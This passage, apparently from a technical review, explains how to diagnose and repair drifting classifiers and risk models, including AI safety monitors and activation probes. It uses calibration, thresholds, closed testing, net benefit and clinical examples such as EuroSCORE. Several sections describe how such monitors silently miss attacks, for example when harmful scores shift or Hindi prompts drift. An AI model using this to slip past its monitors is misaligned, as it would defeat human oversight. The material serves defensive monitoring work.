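Reweighting made no difference on the real changes of task, where the average Brier score was 0.362 with or without it. The method estimates its weights from a classifier that tries to tell old inputs from new ones, and here that classifier typically separated them perfectly. No old cases resembled the new ones, so giving some of them more weight could not help. The very long prompts on which Google's averaging probe failed pose the same problem. If the training data contained only short prompts, reweighting them adds no information about how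 attacks look in prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Why concept shift needs new labels

In a concept shift, every score can stay the same while the right answers change, because a score depends only on the input. An owner without labels then sees no difference. Afrin and Shihab simulated an extreme version by reversing the relation between score and correctness. The Brier score was 0.314, and weighting did not change it even with the true weights, which were all 1 because the inputs had not changed.

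The size of the repair needed depends on how evenly the change affects different cases. If better surgery halves every patient's odds of death, all the log-odds fall by 0.69, and a new intercept corrects for the change. If every risk factor comes to matter 20% less, a slope of 0.8 corrects for that. In general, an intercept and slope are enough when the new log-odds are a straight-line function of the old ones.

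A policy change usually affects some kinds of request more than others. Suppose a safety classifier gives questions about lock-picking and questions about cooking the same 1% chance of violating policy, and the company then forbids help with lock-picking. Recalibration can't separate the two, because it gives requests with the same old score the same new score. If lock-picking makes up 5% of the requests scored at 1%, recalibration raises the score of every request in that group to about 6%. Separating them requires retraining the classifier or adding a rule for lock-picking.

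### When the scores of each class move

Many shifts change the score distribution of one or both classes. Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and the mean is 0 for benign cases and 2 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of benign cases. The table shows two changes from this starting point.

| Situation | Threshold | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
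|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2.326 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Both means rise by 0.7 | 2.326 | 5.2% | 65% | 0.92 |
| Both means rise by 0.7, threshold re-set | 3.026 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Harmful mean falls from 2 to 1 | 2.326 | 1% | 9% | 0.76 |
| Harmful mean falls from 2 to 1, threshold lowered | 1.326 | 9.2% | 37% | 0.76 |

When the scores of both classes rise by the same amount, false alarms increase fivefold, but the monitor ranks cases as well as before. Raising the threshold by 0.7 restores both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, and the owner can find the new threshold from benign cases alone. If the monitor also reports probabilities, subtracting 1.4 from the log-odds corrects them.

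When only the harmful cases shift, the false positive rate stays the same, so an owner who watches only that rate won't notice that the monitor now misses 91% of attacks instead of 63%. Lowering the threshold can bring detection back to 37%, but it produces nine times as many false alarms. Recalibration can still correct the probabilities. At a prevalence of 1%, a case at the original threshold had a 12.5% chance of being harmful at launch and now has a 5.9% chance. A slope of 0.5 and a new intercept correct the probability exactly at every score, but they leave the AUROC at 0.76. Raising the AUROC requires new weights or new inputs, and either helps only if the inputs still contain something that separates harmful cases from benign ones.

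*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a similar result by Varshney, who also used constructed scores. Choosing a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost when all scores moved by the same amount, but less than half of that lost when the signal weakened.

The same example shows that a label-free prevalence estimate can be badly wrong when its assumption is false. Suppose attacks stay at 1% of traffic while both means rise by 0.7. The monitor now flags 5.8% of traffic, and Lipton's formula, with the launch rates, gives an estimated attack prevalence of 13%. The prevalence correction would then add 2.7 to every log-odds, when the right repair is to subtract 1.4. If only the harmful mean falls instead, the share flagged drops from 1.36% to 1.08%, and the formula's estimate is 0.23%. Attacks would seem to the owner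 to have become about four times rarer, when the monitor is actually catching fewer of them.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of a model that answers questions about videos, and predicts whether the model has seen enough of the video to answer. On an outside benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time at its old threshold and 87% of the time at a threshold chosen with labels from that benchmark. A prevalence estimate could not have found the new threshold, because it is calculated from the share of cases above the old one, which had stopped working. The two accuracies add up to almost 100%, as they would if nearly every case scored between the two thresholds, so the 87% alone is not evidence that the probe ranks cases well.

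### Groups that drift in opposite directions

A single correction assumes the shift is the same for all traffic. Suppose the same monitor's traffic is half English and half Hindi, and all English scores rise by 0.7 while all Hindi scores fall by 0.7. The owner re-sets the threshold to flag 1% of all benign prompts, which puts it at about 2.76.

| Language | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
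|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0% | 48% |
| Hindi | 0.03% | 7% |
| Both together | 1.0% | 27% |

The overall false-positive rate is on target, but the monitor misses almost all attacks written in Hindi. Separate thresholds of 3.026 for English and 1.626 for Hindi would restore the launch rates in both languages. Retraining is unnecessary because the AUROC within each language is still 0.92. The drop in pooled AUROC from 0.92 to 0.87 could mislead the owner into retraining, but it occurs because some benign English prompts now score higher than harmful Hindi ones.

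Probabilities can hide the same problem. If 73% of English prompts scored at 50% are now harmful, but only 27% of Hindi prompts with that score are, then an equal mix of the two is still harmful 50% of the time. A calibration check that pools the languages would show no error at that score, even though the score is off by 23 points for each language.

Differences this large occur in practice. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that judge whether medical statements are correct. For one language model, the threshold that gave the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across registers (styles of language). Any single threshold would therefore have failed in some registers.

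Correcting each group separately takes more labels. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labelled predictions are needed to certify that at least 90% of the predictions a system acts on are right, when the true figure is 95%. For an 80% chance of certifying this, a single group needs 179 labelled predictions. Fifty groups need 450 each, because the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once, which brings the total to 22,500. An owner therefore has to choose which groups, such as languages, customers or the classifier's own verdicts, matter enough to correct separately.

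### What unlabelled scores cannot settle

Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that unlabelled scores, however many there are, cannot establish a monitor's calibration error. Suppose a monitor gives half its cases a score of 25% and the other half 75%. The scores may be exactly right, or the relation may have reversed, so that cases scored 25% are positive 75% of the time and cases scored 75% are positive 25% of the time. Both situations produce the same scores and the same overall share of positives, but the average calibration error is 0 in the first and 50 points in the second.

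Access to the inputs doesn't help either. Imagine that all new cases have the same input, and that either 25% or 75% of them are positive. Any procedure without labels from the new traffic must give the same answer q in both situations. Since 25% and 75% are 50 points apart, q is wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. More unlabelled cases of the same kind don't lower this minimum error.

*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR, proves a version of this for activation probes. As Shire and Kim describe it, the paper studies probes that predict the errors of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Training such a model further mostly shifted all of a probe's scores by the same amount, which preserved their ranking but made the probabilities drift. If the shift is the same for every case and the prompts have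 not changed, the owner can correct it without labels by subtracting the change in the average score. But the paper also shows that no correction calculated from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated after every possible update.

The same problem affects systems that output a set of possible labels instead of exact probabilities. Such a system might guarantee that the set contains the right label 95% of the time. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that, without labels from the new data or assumptions about the shift, a method with this guarantee must in the worst case return sets that contain, on average, at least 95% of all possible labels. In that case, a monitor with two labels would return an average of at least 1.9 labels per input, so it would answer "harmful or benign" to nearly everything.

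These are worst cases, and an owner who can defend an assumption can do better. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) adapts a language model's confidence scores to new prompts using 500 labelled old prompts and 500 unlabelled new ones. Across changes in difficulty, task and subject, the method's squared error was 5% to 16% lower than that of a correction fitted only to the old labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) corrects a model without labels by comparing it with another that is already approximately calibrated. It recommends using a small labelled set to choose the second model when nobody knows which one to trust. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing labels, and unlabelled data cannot fully check that assumption.

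The limit also doesn't apply to re-setting a threshold on stored benign prompts, whose labels the owner already knows. A few labels from the new traffic can rule out the worst possibilities, as the 16-label result suggests, but they don't guarantee an improvement. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, repairing the probe with labels helped when the share of positives had changed but made accuracy slightly worse when it hadn't. To tell which case applies, the owner needs to know the share of positives in the new data.

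### Prevalence and concept shift in one system

Priye and colleagues compared the two kinds of shift on a system that sorts users' requests by intent, such as booking a flight. The system acts on its prediction only if a reliability score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Precision is the share of those actions that are correct, with a target of 90%, and coverage is the share of requests the system acts on. Some requests are out of scope because they match none of the known intents, so acting on them is always an error. The team trained five models and ran each through every scenario 30 times.

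The prevalence shift raised the out-of-scope share from 6.25% in the original evaluation data to 30%. The concept shift, which the paper calls conditional shift, left the requests unchanged and turned a fraction of the confident, correct predictions into errors.

| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | None | 75.3% | Not given |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
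| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident predictions made wrong | New threshold from fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident predictions made wrong | New threshold from fresh labels | No action | 0% |

The team could repair the prevalence shift with old labels alone when it knew the new proportions. When it had to estimate the proportions using a classifier that distinguished old requests from new ones, precision stayed below the target. The higher coverage in that row is not an advantage, because the system was acting on requests it should have left alone.

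Reweighting could not correct the concept shift because the requests had not changed. Fresh labels restored the target precision at 5% severity but roughly halved coverage. At 10% severity, the system abstained on every request in every repetition. The errors fell on predictions with high reliability scores, so raising the threshold could not remove them. With one in ten of even the most confident predictions wrong, the error rate was already at the 10% limit. Required sample sizes grow steeply near that limit. In the calculation for fifty groups, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% increases the labels needed per group from 450 to 13,407.

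Smaller concept shifts were hard even to notice. Priye's team simulated a monitoring rule that labelled 5% of traffic and tested for a change at 40 points in time. When 2.5% of confident predictions had become wrong, the rule detected the shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time, and the system had already acted on the requests that arrived before detection.

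## Choosing the repair from labelled cases

Labelled cases from the new traffic can answer questions that unlabelled scores leave open, but owners usually have only a small sample of them. Random variation in a small sample can look like any of the shifts above, and a large repair may overfit it. The owner therefore has to judge what has changed and how large a repair the sample can support.

### What each diagnostic measures

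The calibration intercept measures error in the average prediction, and the slope measures error in the predictions' spread. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* applies a formula for the risk of lung inflammation after radiotherapy to 100 new patients, 25 of whom developed it. The formula ranked these patients about as well as the original ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.71, and the slope of 1.13 shows that the spread was nearly right. However, the intercept was −1.04, which means the formula overstated patients' odds by a factor of about 2.8. Since the error was mainly in the average, the natural repair is a new intercept.

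The Brier score would have hidden this problem, because it improved from 0.215 to 0.207. Brier scores tend to fall when an outcome becomes rarer, whatever the quality of the model. Predicting a 25% risk for all 100 patients would have scored 0.188, which is better than the formula's score.

An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee good calibration. Suppose a monitor gives a third of cases a score of 10%, a third 50% and a third 90%, and the observed rates are 15%, 40% and 95%. The errors cancel, so the intercept is exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, but the middle group is off by 10 points. A calibration curve, which plots the observed rate at each score, shows the error. *Validation of the kidney failure risk equation*, a study protocol, plans a smoothed curve for this reason and sets no statistical cut-off for acceptable calibration.

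| Diagnostic | What it measures | Repair to consider | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept | Average predicted risk against the observed rate | New intercept | Errors that cancel out |
| Calibration slope | Spread of the log-odds | New intercept and slope | Bends in the curve |
| Calibration curve | Observed rate at each predicted risk | Isotonic regression or another flexible map | Groups with opposite errors |
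| Subgroup calibration | The same measures within each group | Separate corrections, or new weights | Groups that nobody defined |
| AUROC | Ranking | Refit or new inputs | Wrong probabilities, and poor detection at low false-positive rates |

*Learning from drops*, a review of blood tests for cancer, gives the usual rule, which is to recalibrate if discrimination has held up and to consider new weights if the relation between inputs and outcome has changed substantially. But a fall in AUROC is weak evidence that new weights are needed, because a change in case mix alone can cause it.

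### When a lower AUROC needs no repair

Some populations are harder to rank than others. Suppose a model gives every patient at two hospitals the correct risk. At the first, half the patients have a 10% risk and half a 90% risk, and the AUROC is 0.90. At the second, half have a 40% risk and half a 60% risk, and the AUROC is 0.60. Refitting the model on the same inputs could not improve the ranking at the second hospital, because the risks are already correct.

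Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, propose benchmark values that distinguish the effect of case mix from wrong weights, and demonstrate them on data from two trials in brain-injured patients. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* explains that one of the two benchmarks, the model-based AUROC, is the value to expect in the new population if the model is correct. It needs no labels, because a case with a predicted risk of 40% can count as 0.4 of a positive and 0.6 of a negative. At the second hospital it is 0.60. If the observed AUROC is also 0.60, case mix explains the whole fall from 0.90. If the observed AUROC is 0.52, the model fits the new patients badly.

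The other benchmark is the AUROC after refitting the weights on the new cases. Once corrected for overfitting, it shows roughly how much ranking performance a refit could recover. A simpler check is to compare the standard deviation of the log-odds in the two populations, since a wider spread makes ranking easier. The standard deviation is 2.2 at the first hospital and 0.4 at the second.

Case mix can account for most of a fall in AUROC. When researchers tested published formulas for acute coronary syndrome on patients from clinical trials, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.70. The median model-based AUROC was 0.71, so wrong weights explained little of the fall.

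The model-based value is misleading when the predictions are too extreme. A monitor that gives half its cases 10% and half 90%, when the true rates are 25% and 75%, has a model-based AUROC of 0.90 and an observed AUROC of 0.75. The monitor already ranks the cases correctly, and its inputs may contain no more useful information, yet the gap suggests that its weights are wrong. Correcting the slope first lowers the model-based value to 0.75, which removes the gap. The refitted benchmark avoids this problem but requires enough labels to refit.

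A change in the mix of groups can also reverse which of two monitors has the higher AUROC. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks cases perfectly within each of three groups but ranks cases from different groups only by which group they belong to. Its AUROC is 1 within any one group and at least 0.75 on any mix of two, but 0.67 on an equal mix of all three. A second score with an AUROC of 0.71 on every mix is therefore worse on any one or two groups but better on the equal mix of three. They also compared 595 pairs of uncertainty scores on 11,019 outputs of a language model, and in 66 pairs one score ranked outputs better within all four tasks but worse on some mix of them. An owner who compares an old probe with a refitted one should therefore test both on the mix of traffic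 expected in deployment, as well as on each group separately.

### Closed testing, step by step

Vergouwe and colleagues choose among the original model, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a full refit by means of likelihood ratio tests. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the outcomes that actually occurred. Freeing more parameters never makes the fitted likelihood worse, so the question is whether the improvement exceeds what chance would produce. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. If the extra parameters are unnecessary, it averages about 1 for each of them, and their number is the test's degrees of freedom. For a model with p weights, the procedure is:

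1. Choose a significance level, such as 5%.
2. Compare the refit with the original model, using p + 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, keep the original and stop.
3. Compare the refit with the model that has only a new intercept, using p degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept and stop.
4. Compare the refit with the model that has a new intercept and slope, using p − 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the recalibrated model. Otherwise adopt the refit.

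This order of steps limits unnecessary updates. If the original model is right, it will be updated only if the second step gives a false positive, which should happen about 5% of the time. Testing every repair separately against the original would create several opportunities for a false positive.

The paper applies the procedure to the prostate and brain-injury formulas described earlier and to a 12-weight formula for serious bacterial infection in children with fever.

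| | Prostate cancer | Brain injury | Children with fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients (with the outcome) | 278 (136) | 822 (281) | 2,019 (223) |
| Calibration intercept and slope | 2.58 and 1.01 | −0.01 and 1.25 | −0.18 and 0.96 |
| Refit against original | 326 on 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001 | 27 on 9, p = 0.002 | 36 on 13, p = 0.001 |
| Refit against new intercept | 7.3 on 7, p = 0.40 | 27 on 8, p = 0.001 | 34 on 12, p = 0.001 |
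| Refit against intercept and slope | Not needed | 18 on 7, p = 0.013 | 33 on 11, p = 0.001 |
| Choice | New intercept | Refit | Refit |

For prostate cancer, the refit improved on the original model by 326, compared with about 8 expected by chance. It improved on the model with only a new intercept by just 7.3, and chance would give about 7. Changing the intercept therefore accounts for 98% of the gain. A researcher who compared the refit only with the original would have adopted it, even though it overfits.

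For brain injury, the procedure chose the refit, although refitting raised the AUROC by only 0.01. Some of the new weights look odd. The refit gave patients who could obey commands a higher risk than similar patients who could only locate the source of pain, whereas the original formula gave them a slightly lower one. This reversal may be a chance effect. Vergouwe's team recommend considering shrinkage when the procedure selects a refit, because overfitting is still possible.

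The intercept and slope can miss large changes in individual weights. In the fever example, both were close to ideal, but the weight for a fast heart rate rose from −0.05 to 0.48 and the weight for looking ill fell from 0.32 to 0.07. These changes largely cancelled out in the overall slope. Despite the changed weights, refitting raised the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.77.

### How sample size affects the choice

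A test may find no significant difference simply because it has too few cases. Vergouwe and colleagues drew patients in random order from each dataset 1,000 times and repeated the procedure as the sample grew, so the amount of evidence changed but the population did not. For prostate cancer, the procedure chose a new intercept at nearly every sample size because the original intercept was so far off. For brain injury, it mostly chose the original model or recalibration in small samples and the refit in large ones. In smaller samples of children with fever, it kept the original model 65% of the time and refitted it 30% of the time.

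This caution helps when the old model is still correct. In simulations of that case, closed testing made an unnecessary update 7% to 8% of the time with five positive cases per weight, and 5% to 6% of the time with 20. Always refitting was much less accurate. For the prostate formula with five positive cases per weight, the average squared error of the weights was 8.0 after a refit and 1.0 after closed testing.

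An owner can check whether a choice is stable by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* does this for two formulas that predict death soon after doctors replace a heart valve through a catheter. It runs closed testing in 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement from the original patients, and records how often the test selects each repair. It also updates the formulas on patients from 2013 to 2016 and tests them on patients from 2017. If the choice varies widely between samples, the data don't clearly favour one repair, and a test on later cases is more informative than the p-value.

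### Scoring every candidate on held-out cases

Likelihood ratio tests suit regression formulas in which each repair is a special case of the next, but not decision trees or a fine-tuned text classifier. Davis and colleagues proposed a more general procedure in 2019. *Updating risk prediction models*, a set of lecture slides by Feng, summarises its selection rule.

The procedure fits each candidate repair to many bootstrap samples of the new data and tests it on the cases each sample leaves out, about 37% of the total. It scores the predictions, for example with the Brier score, then resamples again to estimate how uncertain the differences between candidates are. It chooses the simplest repair that is not significantly worse than the most accurate one. Because the procedure uses only predictions and outcomes, it can compare a new intercept directly with a refitted forest of decision trees.

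In Feng's example, the reference is an entirely new model. Comparing it with each simpler repair gives p-values of 0.001 for a new intercept, 0.06 for a new intercept and slope, and 0.1 for revising a few weights. At the 5% level, the rule selects the new intercept and slope. An alternative is to choose the simplest repair whose error is within one standard error of the lowest error.

In simulations, the procedure usually recommended the repair that suited the shift: no update when nothing had changed, little or no recalibration after a case-mix shift, a new intercept when the outcome rate changed, and a refit when the relation between inputs and outcome changed. On small samples of hospital admissions, it sometimes recommended a simpler repair than later performance justified. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that the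 procedure later guided one retraining and two recalibrations of a kidney-injury model over six years.

### What happens when updates repeat

A deployed monitor may need many updates, and errors in one can carry into the next. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested five strategies for updating a model that predicts the risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted the model to 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, 17.8% of whom died, and applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, 13.2% of whom died. With each strategy, they updated the model on one group of patients and tested it on the next.

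| Strategy | Brier score, updates every quarter | AUROC | Slope | Brier score, updates every two years | AUROC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.114 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.114 | 0.605 | 0.80 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.602 | 0.58 |
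| Refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.114 | 0.601 | 0.57 |

When the model was updated every quarter, recalibration was the best strategy. A quarter contained about 60 deaths, and the refit estimated 15 parameters, or one for every four deaths. The refitted model's predictions were far too extreme, and its Brier score was no better than the original model's. When each update used two years of new data, every updating strategy had the same Brier score. Refitting each quarter on the latest two years of data also worked better than refitting on one quarter, and gave a Brier score of 0.113 and a calibration slope of 0.76.

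Closed testing made no update in 12 of the 24 quarters, recalibrated in 7 and refitted in 5. Each update built on the last one, so a poor refit could persist until a later test rejected it. This probably explains the low slope. Repeated testing also makes unnecessary updates more likely. If nothing changed and the tests were independent, 24 tests at the 5% level would have a 71% chance of triggering at least one unnecessary update.

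The transplant formula was weak, so the comparison provides only limited evidence about refitting a good monitor. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have scored 0.115, only slightly worse than the recalibrated formula. The formula's ranking of patients held little useful information for recalibration to preserve, and refitting on the same inputs may not have improved the predictions much.

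Even recalibration can make calibration worse when nothing has changed. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a constant event rate and found that the intercept and slope were further from their ideal values with updating than without it, because updating added estimation error and brought no benefit. Larger samples reduce that error but include older cases, which may no longer be relevant. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used a moving window of 2,000 hospital patients with COVID-19, a size chosen by using sample-size formulas and testing different window lengths. Tanner (2024), in *Implementation of a dynamic model*, notes that no single updating technique has proved best across sample sizes and kinds of shift.

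### Significant miscalibration and useful repairs

A significant test result doesn't show that an update is a good idea. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) argues against adjusting a model without first asking why it is miscalibrated. In its example, Hospital A develops a formula for predicting cancer recurrence, which is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the pathologists there grade tumours differently. If Hospital B's grading is unusual, recalibrating the formula there makes it worse for most other hospitals. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the original formula is the better choice even at Hospital B.

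Knowing the cause can also help predict where else a repair will work. The prostate formula underestimated indolent cancer in screened men because men who come to a clinic usually have a reason to, and so are more likely than screened men to have aggressive disease. The same explanation applies to other screening programmes. In another case, a family history of prostate cancer predicted risk more strongly in clinical records than in research data because doctors tended to record only striking histories, so the repair concerns how that input is recorded.

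The same objection applies to safety classifiers. If a new team of reviewers mistakenly labels borderline prompts as harmful, recalibration will fit the monitor to their mistakes. But finding the cause takes expertise and good data, and the monitor keeps making decisions in the meantime. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has investigated the cause, and argue that even a partial explanation helps.

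Decision analysis addresses a different question, which is whether the miscalibration leads to worse decisions. Its usual measure is net benefit. For N cases and a threshold probability t,

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold of 12.5% it is 1/7, so catching one attack offsets seven false alarms. A monitor that flags nothing has a net benefit of 0. A repair is worthwhile if, at the thresholds the owner would use, it raises net benefit enough to justify the work of making and testing it.

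In the previous section, the monitor with normally distributed scores gave a 12.5% risk at its launch threshold when attacks were 1% of traffic. The next table shows its net benefit per 10,000 cases before and after the scores of both classes rise.

| Situation | Attacks caught | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 37 | 99 | 23.1 |
| All scores rise by 0.05 | 39 | 113 | 23.0 |
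| All scores rise by 0.7 | 65 | 515 | −8.9 |
| Monitor switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rise of 0.05 makes the monitor overstate every case's odds by about 10%. A test of the intercept on 100,000 random labelled cases would show a significant error about four times in five, but correcting it would gain almost nothing. A rise of 0.7 makes the monitor worse than no monitor, even though it catches more attacks than before and its AUROC is unchanged. Moving the threshold restores the full 23.1.

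*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* reports that a formula from Framingham, Massachusetts, ranked Norwegians' risk of developing high blood pressure about as well as newly developed models did, but overestimated the risk. Its net benefit was lower than theirs at every threshold and fell below zero at higher ones. A simple recalibration brought it close to that of the best new model. Similarly, most of the acute coronary syndrome formulas tested had a high risk of doing net harm without recalibration, especially at thresholds far from the overall outcome rate.

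Measuring net benefit only partly addresses the causal objection. At the hospital that is about to change its grading, recalibration could raise net benefit on today's patients and lower it on next month's. The calculation also depends on a threshold that reflects the actual harm of errors, and many owners of AI monitors have never estimated the harm of a missed attack.

### Thousands of weights, few positives and a fixed alarm budget

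Closed testing fails on a typical activation probe. Suppose the probe has 4,096 weights and there are 1,000 labelled cases, ten of them positive. Because there are more weights than cases, a refit can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, and its log-likelihood is then zero. If the old monitor scores every case at 1%, it cannot rank them, and the test statistic at the second step is about 112. Significance at 4,097 degrees of freedom requires about 4,250, so the procedure would keep the useless monitor. The usual significance cut-offs are not valid here anyway, because they assume many more cases than parameters.

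Collecting more labels is impractical. Five positives per weight, the smallest ratio in the simulations by Vergouwe and colleagues, would require about 20,000 attacks, or two million random cases at a prevalence of 1%. Shrinkage, which penalises large weights, makes a refit possible with fewer cases, but Vergouwe and colleagues left it out of their procedure because it makes the degrees of freedom hard to define. Extra categories add to the problem, because a monitor with three would need twice as many degrees of freedom at the second step in the version of closed testing by Van Calster and colleagues.

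An owner can still use likelihood ratio tests for repairs with few parameters, such as a new intercept, a new slope or a separate intercept for each language. For larger repairs, the owner can compare predictions on held-out cases, as in the Davis procedure. Feng also describes a compromise that works with any model. It keeps the old score, adds a few other inputs and uses a penalty that shrinks unneeded corrections to zero. For a text classifier, those inputs might be the language, prompt length and customer, and the classifier's weights don't change.

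Rare positives limit even the simple diagnostics. For the monitor in the last table, standard formulas give the following approximate 95% margins of error.

| Positives in the sample | Random cases needed | Intercept | Slope | AUROC | True-positive rate at launch threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | ±0.7 | ±0.4 | ±0.08 | ±30 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | ±0.2 | ±0.1 | ±0.03 | ±9 points |
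| 1,000 | 100,000 | ±0.07 | ±0.04 | ±0.01 | ±3 points |

With 100 positives, the owner can estimate the AUROC fairly well but can only narrow the detection rate to between about 28% and 46%. The common rule of 100 positives and 100 negatives is therefore too simple, because the sample needed depends on the monitor, its traffic and the measure that matters. An owner can estimate the required size by simulating cases with a similar spread of scores.

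The owner can find more attacks with the same number of labels by choosing cases by score. In this example, the top-scoring tenth of traffic contains about 75% of the attacks. Labelling 1,000 random cases from that tenth and 1,000 from the rest would find about 78 attacks, compared with 20 among 2,000 cases drawn from all traffic. Each case from the rest must then count nine times as much as one from the top tenth, because it represents nine times as many cases. Only about three of the 78 attacks would come from the rest, so the estimate of how many attacks receive low scores remains uncertain. The weights also invalidate the ordinary likelihood ratio test, but the owner can instead resample separately within each part.

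With a fixed alarm budget, a repair catches more attacks only if it changes which cases reviewers read. If they can read 136 of every 10,000 cases and always take the highest scores, a new intercept or a positive slope has no effect on their selection, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A refit can change the ranking, but a better overall fit doesn't necessarily catch more attacks. The likelihood and the Brier score include every case, so a refit can improve both just by lowering benign scores that were already far below the cut-off.

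It is better to compare the candidates by how many held-out attacks each catches within the same budget of flags. Both monitors should score the same cases, because only the attacks on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose the old monitor catches 37 of 100 held-out attacks. The refit catches 10 that the old monitor missed and misses 3 that the old monitor caught, for a total of 44. The gain would be valuable if it were real, but two equally good monitors would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 about 9% of the time.

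## Clinical models at new hospitals and over time

Some hospitals have followed their risk models for a decade or more. Several models kept ranking patients well while their predicted probabilities became far too high, so recalibration could correct most of the error. However, the first version of Epic's sepsis alert ranked patients poorly, which recalibration cannot fix.

### Stable ranking and growing overprediction

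*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) tests seven models that predict whether a patient will develop sudden kidney damage in hospital. The researchers fitted the models to 2003 admissions from the US Department of Veterans Affairs' national hospital network, then applied them unchanged to admissions from each of the next nine years. Van Calster and colleagues report that the AUROC stayed at about 0.75 but that every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

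The share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. If this had been a pure prevalence shift, the right correction would have been −0.23 on the log-odds scale, which lowers every patient's predicted odds by 21%. But the patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. Changes like these tend to raise a model's predictions, so the correction needed was probably larger.

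The AUROC showed that the model still ranked patients as well as before, but comparing predicted with observed injuries showed that its probabilities were no longer accurate. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed this for nine years. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found the same pattern in a simulation with a falling event rate. The model that was never updated still ranked patients as well as the updated ones, and its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, but its calibration intercept moved further from zero at each step.

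EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster's team summarises its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The last row of the table is calculated from the two averages above it.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
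| Factor by which the formula overstated the odds | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Predicted mortality rose while actual mortality fell. The predictions rose because surgeons were operating on older patients and on more people with a recent heart attack. Better anaesthesia and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on these patients.

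A prevalence correction would have been too small here. The fall in mortality from 4.1% to 2.8% gives a constant of −0.39, but the formula's error on the log-odds scale grew by about 0.72, because patients' risk factors worsened while their mortality fell. A constant fitted to recent outcomes corrects for both changes, but it goes out of date. A hospital that recalibrated EuroSCORE only at the start of the period would have overstated the odds of death about twofold by the end.

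The stable AUROC suggests that the old weights were still useful, but it doesn't prove that one new intercept would have been enough. The mix of procedures also changed, with fewer operations for coronary bypass alone. If survival improved more for some kinds of operation than for others, a single correction would overestimate risk for some and underestimate it for others. Only a calibration check for each kind of operation would find these errors.

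### Why some models drifted more than others

The seven VA kidney models were applied to the same patients, with the same fall in injuries, but their calibration drifted by different amounts. Overprediction grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest (a large set of decision trees) and the neural network. These last two also remained calibrated over ranges of predicted risk that covered more of the admissions.

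*Calibration drift* links these patterns to two causes. Overprediction grew as the rate of kidney injury fell, and the differences between models coincided with changes in the effects of individual predictors. The second link makes sense because a change in a predictor's effect harms a frozen model only to the extent that the model relies on that predictor. Two models with the same AUROC can put very different weight on a laboratory test, for example. If the test becomes less informative, the model that relies on it more may need new weights, while the other may need only a new intercept.

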